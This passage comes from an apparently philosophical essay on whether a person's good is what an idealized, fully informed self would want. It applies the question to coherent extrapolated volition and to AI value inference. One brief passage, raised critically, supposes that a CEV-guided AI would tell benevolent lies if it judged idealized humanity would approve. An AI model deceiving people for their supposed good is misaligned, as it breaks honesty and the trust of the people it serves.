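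Sobel doubts that Ana could compare the lives by recovering all her memories at the end, because suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, especially for someone whose outlook has changed a great deal. After remembering a thousand lives, she might recall the farmer's contentment but no longer see what was good about it. He also suspects the process might drive her mad. A defender could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone enough like Ana to speak for her would go mad, so there would be no sane version of her to consult.

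A defender could also say that the judges would agree, since they are all fully informed versions of one person. But this agreement can't be assumed, because the lives were chosen for producing different outlooks. The defender could instead use a formula to weigh the judges' verdicts, but nobody has said which formula, and different ones would pick different lives.

### Whether the theory needs a complete and exact ranking

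The essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructed Sobel's argument premise by premise and concluded that it depends on one of them, that the informed self must never err. Without that premise, it is no objection that reports leave something out, that the serial judge lives a slightly different life, or that the amnesiac sometimes contradicts herself.

Branwen also thinks the premise proves too much. He applies Rice's theorem from computer science, which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether what it computes has some given non-trivial property. If lives can be as complicated as programs, no judge could evaluate them all without error. But a utilitarian has the same problem if she finds a bomb that will destroy the planet if a certain program ever halts. So does someone who thinks it wrong to switch off a conscious being and cannot tell whether the computer in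 front of her is one. Requiring infallibility would therefore count against every moral view, not this one in particular.

The comparison misses Sobel's complaint that there may be no fact about what is good for Ana. The program either halts or it doesn't, so the utilitarian who guesses wrong is mistaken about a fact. But if Ana's good is by definition what her fully informed self would want, and no possible person fits that description, then an imperfect judge has nothing to be slightly wrong about. Branwen's point is a good defence of a procedure like CEV, as long as the procedure aims at something that doesn't depend on an impossible person's opinion, but it is a much weaker defence of the definition.

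The definition could instead leave some lives unranked. A definition of baldness would be worse if it put a sharp boundary between two heads that differ by one hair. Similarly, if some informed versions of Ana favour the piano and others the farm, perhaps neither life is better for her. This is attractive for close calls. But Sobel's argument is strongest for choices between very different lives, which include the choices people most want help with. A theory that could rank only very similar lives would be of little use to Ana.

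Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, makes the judge's task easier. His judge, modeled on Railton's informed self, compares lives two at a time, and a points system resolves ties and circular preferences. The ranking should be accurate but needn't be perfectly precise, just as people can choose between ice creams without ranking them exactly. Campbell hopes that judges would mostly converge, and that a judge who failed to appreciate some kind of life would come to appreciate it after living enough others.

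Awarding points doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. Suppose Ana prefers the piano to the farm, the farm to teaching, and teaching to the piano. Each life wins once, so one point per win leaves them tied. Counting how strongly she prefers each winner would break the tie, but that requires a common scale for her preferences, which is much more than a rough comparison. The result also depends on which lives are on the list. Ana may prefer the piano to the farm, but the farm may still finish above it if it beats enough of the other lives to score higher.

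Campbell can supply a common scale because he measures only what he calls phenomenal well-being, which is narrower than a person's good. It is how well a life goes for someone "from the inside", and he rates it by how satisfying the life is to experience. A full-information theorist can't use this measure, because the informed self may care about many things besides satisfaction.

Sobel himself later became more hopeful. Bramble, reviewing Sobel's 2016 book *From Valuing to Value*, describes a new postscript to the 1994 paper, in which Sobel doubts that all this experience has to fit into a single consciousness. It might be enough to compare some pairs of possible futures rather than every pair. Or each life might get its own score, such as 74 percent if it satisfies 74 percent of the person's preferences. Bramble doubts that pairwise comparisons would produce a reasonably detailed ranking,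 and he thinks a person's preferences about her actual life lack authority if she knows little about the other lives she might have led. Another problem with the percentage score is that someone who has learned to want almost nothing would score very well.

### Whether the informed self would want the actual self dead

Sobel's remaining worry concerns the informed self's attitude toward the actual person, whom she might think better off dead. The informed self might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after an accident that left us with severe mental damage. Death may sometimes be good for a person, but the informed self might judge it so only because she has known a much better life.

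Yudkowsky answered that the informed self is measuring a loss from her own level, and experiments typically find that people weigh a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as an equal gain. But this extra weight doesn't produce Sobel's result on its own. If the informed life is worth 100, the actual life 30 and death 0, then going from the informed life to the actual one is a loss of 70, and going to death is a loss of 100. Doubling both gives 140 and 200, so death is still worse. To prefer death, she must have stopped thinking that a life like the actual one is worth living. Removing the extra weight on losses would not undo that change in her values.

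Campbell has a case that fits the worry better. Jackie is happily married and doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in the same situation, pities her, and says that if it happened to her, her own life would not be worth living. That afternoon she finds out. Campbell suggests that she may now judge her life less harshly, either because she notices friendships, pleasures and projects that she had undervalued or because she is protecting herself. He doesn't decide which judgment to trust, and learning more about the affair wouldn't settle the question, since the woman in the film was in the same position. Still, the case gives a reason to be wary of harsh judgments of a life made from outside it. An advisor with a vivid sense of how Jackie's life feels to her might be slower to conclude that it isn't worth living.

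A superior self might also want to raise the actual person to its own level instead of wishing her dead. Railton's advisor can't recommend this, because it has to say what she should want in her actual condition. A powerful AI might be able to raise her, but it's a separate question whether she would still be the same person.

Branwen dismisses both the madness and the contempt as anthropomorphism, since an ideal judge need not react as a human would. That is true of ideal judges in general, but this one has to be a version of Ana. Otherwise there would be no reason to let its preferences settle what is good for her. Each human reaction that a theorist removes makes the judge more reliable but also a little less like Ana.

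### Whether the advice would matter to her

Connie Rosati first argues that even if a fully informed advisor is possible, its wishes don't determine what is good for a person. According to Norlin's (1995) review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, her reason is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose someone freely tells her friends their faults. To understand fully how this feels to them, her advisor must be able to empathize with them. If she has no empathy herself, she may not be moved by what this advisor wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it.

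Rosati requires only a fairly loose connection. Shemmer quotes her as allowing that a person may remain unmoved by the thing itself, as long as it matters to them that they would want it under the specified conditions. Rosati also concedes that the advisor can have authority if its standpoint addresses the concerns that made the person look for a better view. But she doubts that full information guarantees this, because becoming fully informed would change someone so much that they might acquire repugnant traits along with the knowledge.

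Sarch (2010) rejects the demand that a person must be capable of caring about something for it to be good for her. He examines five arguments that Rosati gives for this demand and finds that none of them succeeds. Campbell's example of an addict who is forced to give up his addiction, and will never be able to appreciate the change, supports Sarch. It doesn't sound absurd to say that the addict is better off, perhaps because he has regained dignity or autonomy. But this helps full-information theorists little, because if things can be good for people who could never care about them, there is less reason to base a person's good on her desires at all, informed or not.

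In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) accepts more of Rosati's picture but disputes her conclusion. Rosati had objected that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu counts the ideals among the motives. The tactless friend may have no empathy and still wish she were kinder, and an empathetic advisor can appeal to that wish. This seems right for most people, who have some wish to be better than they are. But someone content to be tactless has no such ideal, so Rosati's argument applies to her in full.

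Norlin leaves it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them. But if the theory depends on the answer, what it counts as good for a person will vary with how much weight she gives to the idea of an advisor.

### Whether the advisor has anywhere to stand

Rosati then argues that the advisor could not exist. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy in one respect, because eating either leaves a person's tastes unchanged. But someone choosing between a sympathetic life and an obtuse one is deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them, and to appreciate either life fully she would already have to be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that it had no character of its own, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other.

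Rosati's example strengthens the case against the reply from rough comparison. Campbell's ice creams are hard to rank exactly, but the same person tastes them all, and Sobel's tasters can clear their palates because the ice cream doesn't alter the palates themselves. In Rosati's example, the choice will also change the person who is comparing the options.

Norlin objects that Rosati hasn't shown the advisor to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Beaulieu thinks a good enough memory would let one person appreciate both outlooks. Some people seem to manage a modest version of this. A woman who has lost her religious faith may remember vividly what prayer was like and describe it fairly. But she judges whether she is better off without her faith from her present outlook, and a sister who had become religious, with memories just as good, might disagree. Memory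 helps a person understand both lives, but it doesn't supply the neutral preference that Rosati thinks is missing.

Yudkowsky's approach uses the person's current values as the judge's standpoint, so the judge is not a chameleon with no standpoint of its own. But this gives those values a large advantage. A moderately obtuse man may see little in a life of sympathy and vote to stay as he is. We could let him become somewhat more sympathetic before asking him, but choosing that change over its opposite would favour the sympathetic life before he had judged it.

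The other reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. If "fully informed" meant knowing all that she is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the result, and she speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Shemmer thinks the impossibility argument succeeds against the usual version of the theory, but believes that a revised version of Railton's could avoid it. CEV's "knew more" already requires less than full knowledge, but Yudkowsky's later wish to give people everything the AI knows exposes it to these objections again, because a superintelligent AI would presumably know a great deal about what both lives are like.

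### Information as a cause

Don Loeb argued that information can change a person's desires without improving them, a difficulty that would remain even if someone could be fully informed. Evidence that changes a belief can also support the new belief, but a fact that changes an intrinsic desire may cause the change without supporting the new desire.

Suppose a woman wants to be a nurse and knows that nurses dress wounds. She then watches a hundred hours of accurate film of infected wounds and never wants to enter a hospital again. Brandt holds that a rational desire is one that survives vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts, so on his account her wish to be a nurse now looks irrational. He can't easily call the films irrelevant, because he counts information as relevant to a desire if it would affect that desire. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure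 of the Self*, raises a similar objection. It argues that Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, which undoes associations formed in childhood, is conditioning, and that he confuses this with reasoning. At best, his test would separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones.

Sobel's account of why information matters offers a partial answer. He holds that facts should count because they give a person a more accurate idea of what she wants. A hundred hours of films of wounds give the would-be nurse a less accurate idea of nursing as a whole, so a defender can require that the information be balanced. This deals with the films, but not with someone who happens to be depressed by a balanced account of nursing.

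Proportion is also hard to define, as David Velleman's 1988 objection to Brandt's test helps show. Velleman argued that the test has no definite result until someone decides how to present the facts. The same fact can be presented as a sentence, a diagram or a film, and each may leave a person wanting something different. Suppose one farmer in two hundred has a serious accident each year. Ana could read the figure and feel nothing, or watch the accident and give up the farm. Both presentations are true. Brandt asks for the ideally vivid one, but a vivid film of the accident and a vivid film of an uneventful year would push her in opposite directions, and watching the years of all two hundred farmers would mostly bore her.

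Loeb also doubts that a human being could ever learn enough to be fully informed. Learning it all would take more than a lifetime, a person's judgments might keep changing as she learned more, and a mind that could hold it all would violate the laws of human psychology. Branwen replies that those laws describe only one of the many kinds of mind that physics allows. He is surely right that a larger mind is possible, but we still wouldn't know how such a mind would respond to the accident, or why its response should count as Ana's.

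Velleman's problem could remain even if an AI edited a model of Ana, replacing her false beliefs directly without showing her anything. If human beliefs come with images and emphasis attached, the AI would have to decide whether Ana's new belief about accidents should take the form of a number or a scene. It could run the model with many presentations, in many orders, and act only on wishes that appeared in all of them. This caution would fit Yudkowsky's instruction to leave matters open where the prediction is uncertain. But if Ana's wish for the farm depended on how she pictured the accident, the AI would have no advice to give her about the farm.

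## The case for idealizing less, or not at all

Everyone in this debate accepts that actual desires can mislead, so there is a problem with falling back on them even if nobody can say what a fully informed person would want. Sobel imagines that he has no desire to eat pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. If only his present desires counted, pineapple could do him no good. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, makes a similar complaint about morality. If your disapproval were enough to make something wrong for you, you could never be mistaken about it, and reflection would be pointless. Both examples show that people can be wrong about what is good, but they don't show that we should ask an improved version of the person.

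### Enoch's watch

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve the desires first. He compared this with charging a watch's battery or cleaning its mechanism, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the right time were by definition whatever the watch showed, the watch would be right even with a flat battery.

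Enoch thinks this leaves subjectivists, who hold that a person's desires make things good for her, with a dilemma. They have a natural reason to count her actual desires, because those connect her good to her as she is, but this often gives plainly wrong results. Counting her informed desires gives better results, but if we improve her desires to get closer to the truth about her good, that truth must already exist, and her desires only indicate it.

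Sobel reports that Enoch also responds to other reasons for idealizing. Enoch argues that better results do not justify it on their own, since many different theories could fit the same results. David Lewis had pointed out that people try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure about it. Enoch replies that they do this because they implicitly believe in values independent of themselves. He allows one defense, which is to admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer informed desire as a replacement. This concedes more than it seems to, because Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their theories this way.

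Railton's comparison of the informed self to a measuring instrument suggests another answer to Enoch's question, since an instrument measures something and can be made more accurate. But then Lonnie-Plus's wishes are only evidence of what is good for Lonnie. This is compatible with CEV as long as CEV is only a method, but Enoch's question applies directly to Arbital's definition of "right".

### What information does for a desire

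Sobel himself replies that the informed person does have something independent to get right, which is what the option would really be like, not its value. This is why he asks for an accurate forecast. A desire that survives the forecast is more truly a desire for its object, so a subjectivist can prefer informed desires without first deciding which things are good. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to support what he already believed would be unlikely to choose one whose answers are so hard to find out.

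This works well for the woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, because she already has a desire for the forecast to correct, but it works less well for the pineapple case. Sobel has no existing desire for pineapple, so tasting it would have to create one. The new desire would be for pineapple as it really is, but that doesn't explain why a desire he lacks should count now. Most of us probably assume that he already wants to eat things he enjoys, and that desire would explain why pineapple would be good for him.

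Donald Hubin builds a theory on this thought by counting only the intrinsic desires a person actually has. If she is disappointed when she gets what she asked for, that is a sign she never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel concedes that this makes actual desires a much more attractive basis, and perhaps one that gives equally good results. Enoch would still ask why intrinsic desires should count when others don't.

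Enoch and Sobel also disagree about what makes a person's good seem alien to her. Enoch thinks it will seem alien unless it is connected to her actual motives. Sobel points out that people disown some of their actual desires, and that nobody feels threatened when a parent says "try it, you might like it" or a local recommends a restaurant. He seems right about restaurants, where the visitor can easily imagine enjoying the meal. But she may not feel the same about advice from someone whose whole outlook had changed.

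Sobel's argument also supports "knew more" much better than "thought faster". One bite gives him an accurate idea of how pineapple tastes, and an extra week of thought would add little. He observes that Lewis required only accurate imagination and Bernard Williams only the absence of false beliefs, presumably because a person doesn't need every truth to know what an option would be like. So once a person understands her options, the argument gives her no reason to think for fifty years or with more neurons. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

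### Theories that manage with less

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends the view that a person's well-being consists in the fulfillment of the desires she has. He rejects two reasons for moving to a version that corrects her knowledge. The first is that the simple theory can't deal with desires based on false beliefs, but Murphy holds that it can do so in a principled way. Fred's boxes illustrate how this might work. Getting box A doesn't give Fred the diamond he wants, and we can see this without imagining a better-informed Fred.

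Murphy rejects the other reason for idealizing, which is that a false belief taints any desire it produces. Suppose a girl takes up the cello because she wrongly believes that her grandmother played it, and comes to love it. Learning the truth wouldn't make the cello any less good for her. This seems right, and it is a reason not to extrapolate by removing every desire that began in error. But the simple theory still has trouble with the pineapple example, and more trouble with someone who has no existing desire, however general, that an unfamiliar good would satisfy.

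Eden Lin has suggested handling such cases without an informed self. On his view, Same World Subjectivism, whether a thing is good for a person depends on her attitude to it in the situation where she has it. If Sobel would like pineapple while eating it, it would be good for him in that situation, even though he doesn't want it now. The view requires a hypothetical situation, but not an improved version of the person. It shares a difficulty with using experience as a judge, though, because the heroin addict is also enthusiastic about heroin when he has it.

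Dorsey thinks subjectivists do have to idealize, but not in the way most of them suppose. He argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked how different its roles can be. This matters for CEV because an argument for making a person's existing values consistent with one another may not support giving her experiences that would produce new values.

Shemmer keeps the informed self but limits what it may recommend. A person's informed self can reasonably want her to have a desire only if it would be rational for her to adopt that desire on learning that her informed self wanted her to. A man about to drink petrol he thinks is gin is an easy case, because someone could show him evidence of what is in the glass. But suppose he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and tasting vanilla has caused his informed self to prefer it. Shemmer argues that his informed self's experience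 gives him no reason to want vanilla too, unless vanilla supplies something he already wants.

Shemmer rejects the reply that the person wants pleasure and vanilla would give him more of it, because a desire theory was supposed to explain pleasure in terms of desire and so can't rely on pleasure here. It also wouldn't help if his informed self reported that a mango gives exactly the delight he remembers from some earlier treat, since nobody can check that the two experiences feel alike. The informed self's tastes can't provide a fixed standard either, because they may keep changing as it goes on living. Only advice based on the person's own desires and on publicly available information avoids all these problems.

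Shemmer accepts that this limit has odd results. A man in the mood for an action film goes to the latest Bond film and has a terrible time, though there is nothing wrong with it as an action film. He would have loved a drama, and we want to say that it would have been better for him, but no fact available beforehand would have given him a reason to choose it. Shemmer concludes that we must either give up the theory or change our idea of well-being. There may be a third option in this case, because the man could come to trust an advisor whose film recommendations had always turned out well.

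A good record with films wouldn't help with another of Shemmer's examples, a man who despises gay people. His informed self has lost this prejudice after two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, and thinks he would be much happier without it. If the man heard this, he would conclude that his informed self had been bewitched or gone mad. On Shemmer's account, the informed self then can't reasonably want him to change. This limit prevents the informed self from imposing on people, but it also rules out the kind of moral correction Yudkowsky most hopes for.

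### Choosing the procedure

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith asks how anyone could choose the right way to idealize a person. He had been inclined to believe you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value, because this view lets people be wrong about their values without supposing that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes.

He suspects that the view gets much of its appeal from easy cases. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no consciousness. He would only need to learn that fact to see his mistake. Giovanni, by contrast, has three beliefs that conflict: that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two. He has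 to give up one of them, and he can't settle which by learning more facts.

If a robot's goal of making paperclips were written in one place in its program, we could read it there and wouldn't need to idealize anything. Carlsmith assumes that people's goals aren't written in one place. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and the procedure used to untangle them determines what counts as their values. He considers three ways to choose that procedure.

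One option is to choose a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, because someone who has it needn't worry about missing something. But if partial knowledge can't determine what Giovanni should want for its own sake, complete knowledge can't either. The theorist has to add something, such as empathy, a calm mood, or a rule for weighing intuitions against principles, and it is hard to justify choosing a calm mood over a passionate one. If we were looking for an independent truth, we could pick whatever finds it most reliably, but here the result is true only because the procedure produced it. Borrowing a rule from science, such as a preference for simple theories, doesn't help unless we can explain why it should apply to values. Carlsmith also doubts that enough of the original creature would remain once it had enormous knowledge. For example,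 someone deciding whether to put down a dog wouldn't ask what it would want if it had a mind the size of a galaxy.

Another way to choose a procedure is to use the one the person favours now. But she may be torn between several, and resolving to use the best one won't settle the matter, any more than it would for a group that can't agree on how to vote. Her choice might also depend on the weather or on what she had for breakfast. And this approach lets her opinions about procedure override everything else she wants. Suppose, for example, that Harriet has a sadistic wish to see her co-worker fail, and also wishes that she didn't have it. CEV's phrase "more the people we wished we were" gives priority to the second wish, but Carlsmith asks why one desire should outrank the other. Finally, the approach implies that a person's opinions about procedure can never be wrong, yet someone who found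 that her favourite method required her to give up something she cherished might reasonably give up the method instead.

That suggests using the procedure she would favour if she were idealized, but then we need to know how to idealize her. Yudkowsky illustrated this circularity with the word "flongy", and here too her approval afterwards would prove little. We could let ten copies of her think for a thousand years, with ten more checking each step, but it is hard to see why we should stop there rather than use a hundred copies or a billion years.

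The last approach has the most serious problem, because it is circular as a definition. The other two may only leave the answer vague or dependent on a choice that nobody can fully justify. Carlsmith suggests that different procedures might converge, and that if they don't, the vagueness may be as tolerable as that of the word "bald". He also expects that none of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend his resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him however much those selves disagreed about other things.

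Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values. Suppose a woman should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has it. Asking what she would do gets her no further, so she has to choose. Carlsmith thinks choices like this are needed throughout the process, not only at the end. When a friend worries that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith tells him he is free to reject that self. Carlsmith admits that he can't yet explain how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. This is a serious gap, because if a person may reject any idealized self, it is unclear what could make the rejection a mistake.

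But he thinks some hypothetical selves deserve considerable deference. He imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and watch how alternative histories turn out, with unlimited patience but not much more intelligence than he has. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. He trusts it partly because it is so ordinary, and his trust weakens as he imagines the ghost founding civilizations and building minds he can't understand. This growing gap between him and the ghost is close to what Yudkowsky calls distance. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano suggested proceeding in small steps, with each slightly improved self approving the next, much as CEV uses one definition of wisdom to find a better one. He warned that even the first step might favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others.

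Carlsmith says he is not objecting to procedures that a person might actually use because they improve on her present judgment, so much of his argument does not apply to the 2004 version of CEV. His conclusion is a bigger problem for that version, because if a value exists only once a person has chosen it, an AI that predicts her choice and acts on the prediction has chosen for her. CEV's best answer is to leave such choices open, though the AI would have to know which ones they are.

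### Dropping the idealized target

Carlsmith doubts that one person's idealized selves would agree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing … quilt*, have a similar doubt about humanity. They say much work on AI alignment rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would end up agreeing. They propose to do without this axiom, comparing it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

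Leibo and colleagues see CEV as an example of what the blogger Scott Alexander called mistake theory, which treats disagreement as the result of error. They prefer to treat disagreement as permanent. Some people think a fair division gives everyone the same share, while others would divide according to need, effort or rank, and more thought may not lead them to agree. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep the peace without agreement on values. Leibo and colleagues therefore want many AI systems suited to different settings, with communities shaping the norms of the systems they use and no single authority in charge. They warn that trying to impose one vision could become coercive towards anyone who doesn't fit it.

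CEV's best answer is that it requires agreement before acting but doesn't assume there will be any. Leibo and colleagues recognize that sophisticated versions of CEV treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. They also distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. Applying that distinction requires a way to tell the two apart, which extrapolation is meant to provide. They argue that real disagreements often persist after people get more education and more time to think, but the changes imagined in CEV are much larger than any that people have undergone.

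Two points still count against CEV. First, wherever it acts, it puts what people would want ahead of what they now say they want, and calling the result coherent doesn't show that they have accepted it. Second, if extrapolated wishes agree on very little, most decisions will be left to the courts and legislatures that Leibo and colleagues want to strengthen, so CEV would need something like their proposal anyway.

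*Positive Alignment* adopts the same principles of local control and shared authority, and would have AI help people flourish without imposing an idealized picture of the good life. Users would decide for themselves what the system should aim at. A user could authorize it to bring her immediate actions into line with her higher-order goals, so it wouldn't always defer to what she wants at the moment. This is a modest idealization based on her actual attitudes, and Carlsmith's question about Harriet applies to it. Its advantage over CEV is that she has agreed to it and could presumably withdraw. CEV's defenders can answer that her goals may rest on mistakes, which her consent wouldn't correct.

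*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* keeps part of the method of extrapolation but objects that CEV still judges success by what people would want. It proposes training AI for competence, meaning that the AI tracks reality well enough to solve the user's problem, subject to constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These constraints would forbid benevolent lies, whereas a CEV-guided AI would tell them if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve.

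Yudkowsky could reply that people who knew more would probably see the danger of letting a powerful AI lie to them, and would want to forbid it. That prediction is reasonable, but the constraint would protect people even if the prediction were wrong. His stronger reply is about goals. The paper calls its requirements objective as means, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs and predictable rules. It lets the user's goal define success, and treats disputes about goals as legitimate differences of value. This may be enough for an assistant helping someone with a business plan, but an AI powerful enough to reshape the world would also need a way to decide between conflicting goals, and accuracy and competence wouldn't provide one.

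The paper doesn't entirely give up extrapolation either. One of its recommendations for researchers is a system that learns what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. Fred needed this kind of correction with the boxes.

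## Which knowledge the extrapolated person should be given

The correction Fred needed has a simple general form. The AI keeps the person's values as they are, replaces her beliefs about the world with its own, and works out what she would then choose. In the notation of decision theory, it looks for the act *a* with the highest expected value:

Expected value of *a* = Σₛ P_AI(*s* | *a*) × U_person(*s*)

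Here *s* runs over the possible outcomes, P_AI is the probability the AI gives to each outcome if she performs the act, and U_person is how much the outcome is worth to her.

Suppose a thirsty woman finds a glass of clear liquid. Drinking water is worth 1 to her, drinking bleach −1000, and not drinking 0. She is 99.99 percent sure that the glass holds water, so she values drinking at 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−1000) = 0.8999, and she drinks. The AI saw someone fill the glass and is 98 percent sure that it holds bleach. It uses its own probabilities and her values to calculate that drinking is worth 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1000) = −979.98, so it refuses the glass on her behalf.

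It would refuse even if it thought the glass almost certainly held water. Drinking stops being worthwhile once the chance of bleach exceeds 1 in 1001, so a 0.2 percent chance is enough reason to refuse. But if bleach were worth only −100 to her, she should accept that risk. The AI therefore has to know how much she dislikes bleach, not just that she does.

This reading of "knew more" avoids some of the problems with full information. Nobody has to absorb everything the AI knows or watch films of hospital wards, and no new desires can appear in the process. But it depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail: that the AI can find out what the person values separately from what she believes, that her values still make sense in the world as the AI understands it, and that learning facts should leave those values unchanged.

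### Telling beliefs from values

A brain doesn't store probabilities and values in separate lists, so the AI has to infer both, most obviously from what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine them. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores actions by how much she wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her errors and biases. They also assume the AI knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so further observation could teach it nothing. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

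A woman who drinks from a glass may want water and believe that the glass holds it. She may want nothing and drink by reflex. Or she may be perfectly perverse, hating water and always doing the opposite of what she wants. Her refusing a bottle labelled "bleach" wouldn't rule out the last explanation, because a perverse woman who loved bleach would also refuse it.

The perverse explanation need not be complicated, although most people would reply that it is absurdly so. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that predicts everything she does must contain about as much information as her behaviour. "Whatever she does is what she wanted" adds almost nothing to that, so it is among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only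 a line or two of code, so the hypothesis that her values are the exact opposite of what we think is about as simple as the ordinary one.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how biased she is and where. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conjecture but do not prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of such a person would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

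An AI that assumed she wanted whatever she did would let her drink the bleach. To do better, it needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Humans must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known decision puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

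This result isn't a reason to give up on the formula. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a promising method that starts by assuming that people are nearly rational, then adjusts for their systematic errors. Yudkowsky's AI might also have a complete readout of the person's brain, which should rule out some of the implausible explanations, though someone would still have to say what in a brain counts as wanting. But "replace her beliefs and keep her values" is not a neutral instruction, because the programmers have to supply part of the theory of what she values before the AI can correct anything.

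Even a perfectly rational person's choices wouldn't reveal all her values. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what it would mean for an AI to learn human values, describes someone who reasons without error and cares about the happiness of people she will never meet or affect. None of her choices can show how much she cares about them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx concludes that an AI must predict most of a person's values from the small sample that her actions reveal. The missing values are important for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, because it could affect people whom the person herself can't.

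### Wishes about things that don't exist

Suppose the AI has somehow separated a man's values from his beliefs, and his deepest wish is to serve God. Suppose also that there is no God and the AI knows it. The formula then gives every outcome in which he serves God a probability of zero, so the AI would act only on his lesser wishes, such as having a well-kept garden. If the AI instead allowed a one-in-a-million chance that God exists, and the man valued serving God ten million times as much as anything else, that wish would outweigh everything else he cares about. Neither result looks like what he would want if he knew more.

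In his case the formula at least gives an answer, but de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes cases in which it may give none. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If its programmers replace its physics with quantum mechanics, the new model may not include atoms. The agent then cannot tell whether a state of the world meets its goal.

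*The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. An AI will predict badly if it uses her picture of the world, but its own picture contains no ghosts for her value to refer to.

De Blanc proposes translating between the two models. For each state in the new model, the agent finds the states in the old model that correspond to it most closely and applies its old values to those. The best translation is the one that lets each model most accurately reproduce the other's predictions. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions and then discovers that there are five. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions,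 and left the goal at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. It also relies on the two models being alike, and the AI's model may contain nothing that resembles God in the believer's model.

Some concepts are much safer. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when one agent can be certain that another can reconstruct its concept. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them by different hidden quantities, each of which accounts for everything the two parts have in common. The first agent's quantity is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever quantity the second uses, if and only if either part alone reveals the first agent's quantity. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition. We can determine the temperature from any large chunk of the gas,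 and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one chunk from the details of another. If the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem still holds approximately.

This is reassuring for de Blanc's agent, and probably for people who value many ordinary things, but it helps only some religious believers. Someone who thinks of God as the order found throughout nature might find that the AI has the same concept under another name. But someone who expects God to answer prayers makes different predictions from the AI's, so the theorem doesn't apply to what he expects.

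The theorem also doesn't cover what should happen to a wish whose object doesn't exist. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* considers someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants and then learns that there is no God. Learning this doesn't determine how he should respond. He could grieve for something that nothing can replace, look for the closest thing to a God and obey that, or go back to the feelings he had before he adopted the theory and apply them to the world as it is. The page presents the last option as the most appealing, but grants that each is consistent and that someone who had settled on any of them would see no reason to change.

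Arbital's everyday example of extrapolation is a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade. We bring her the lemonade because we think she would ask for it if she knew. Lemonade works because she was thirsty or wanted something sweet. The same approach might work for some believers, who may have wanted guidance or a purpose that they could find elsewhere. It might not work for someone who loved God and wanted nothing further from him, because a substitute would not be what they loved.

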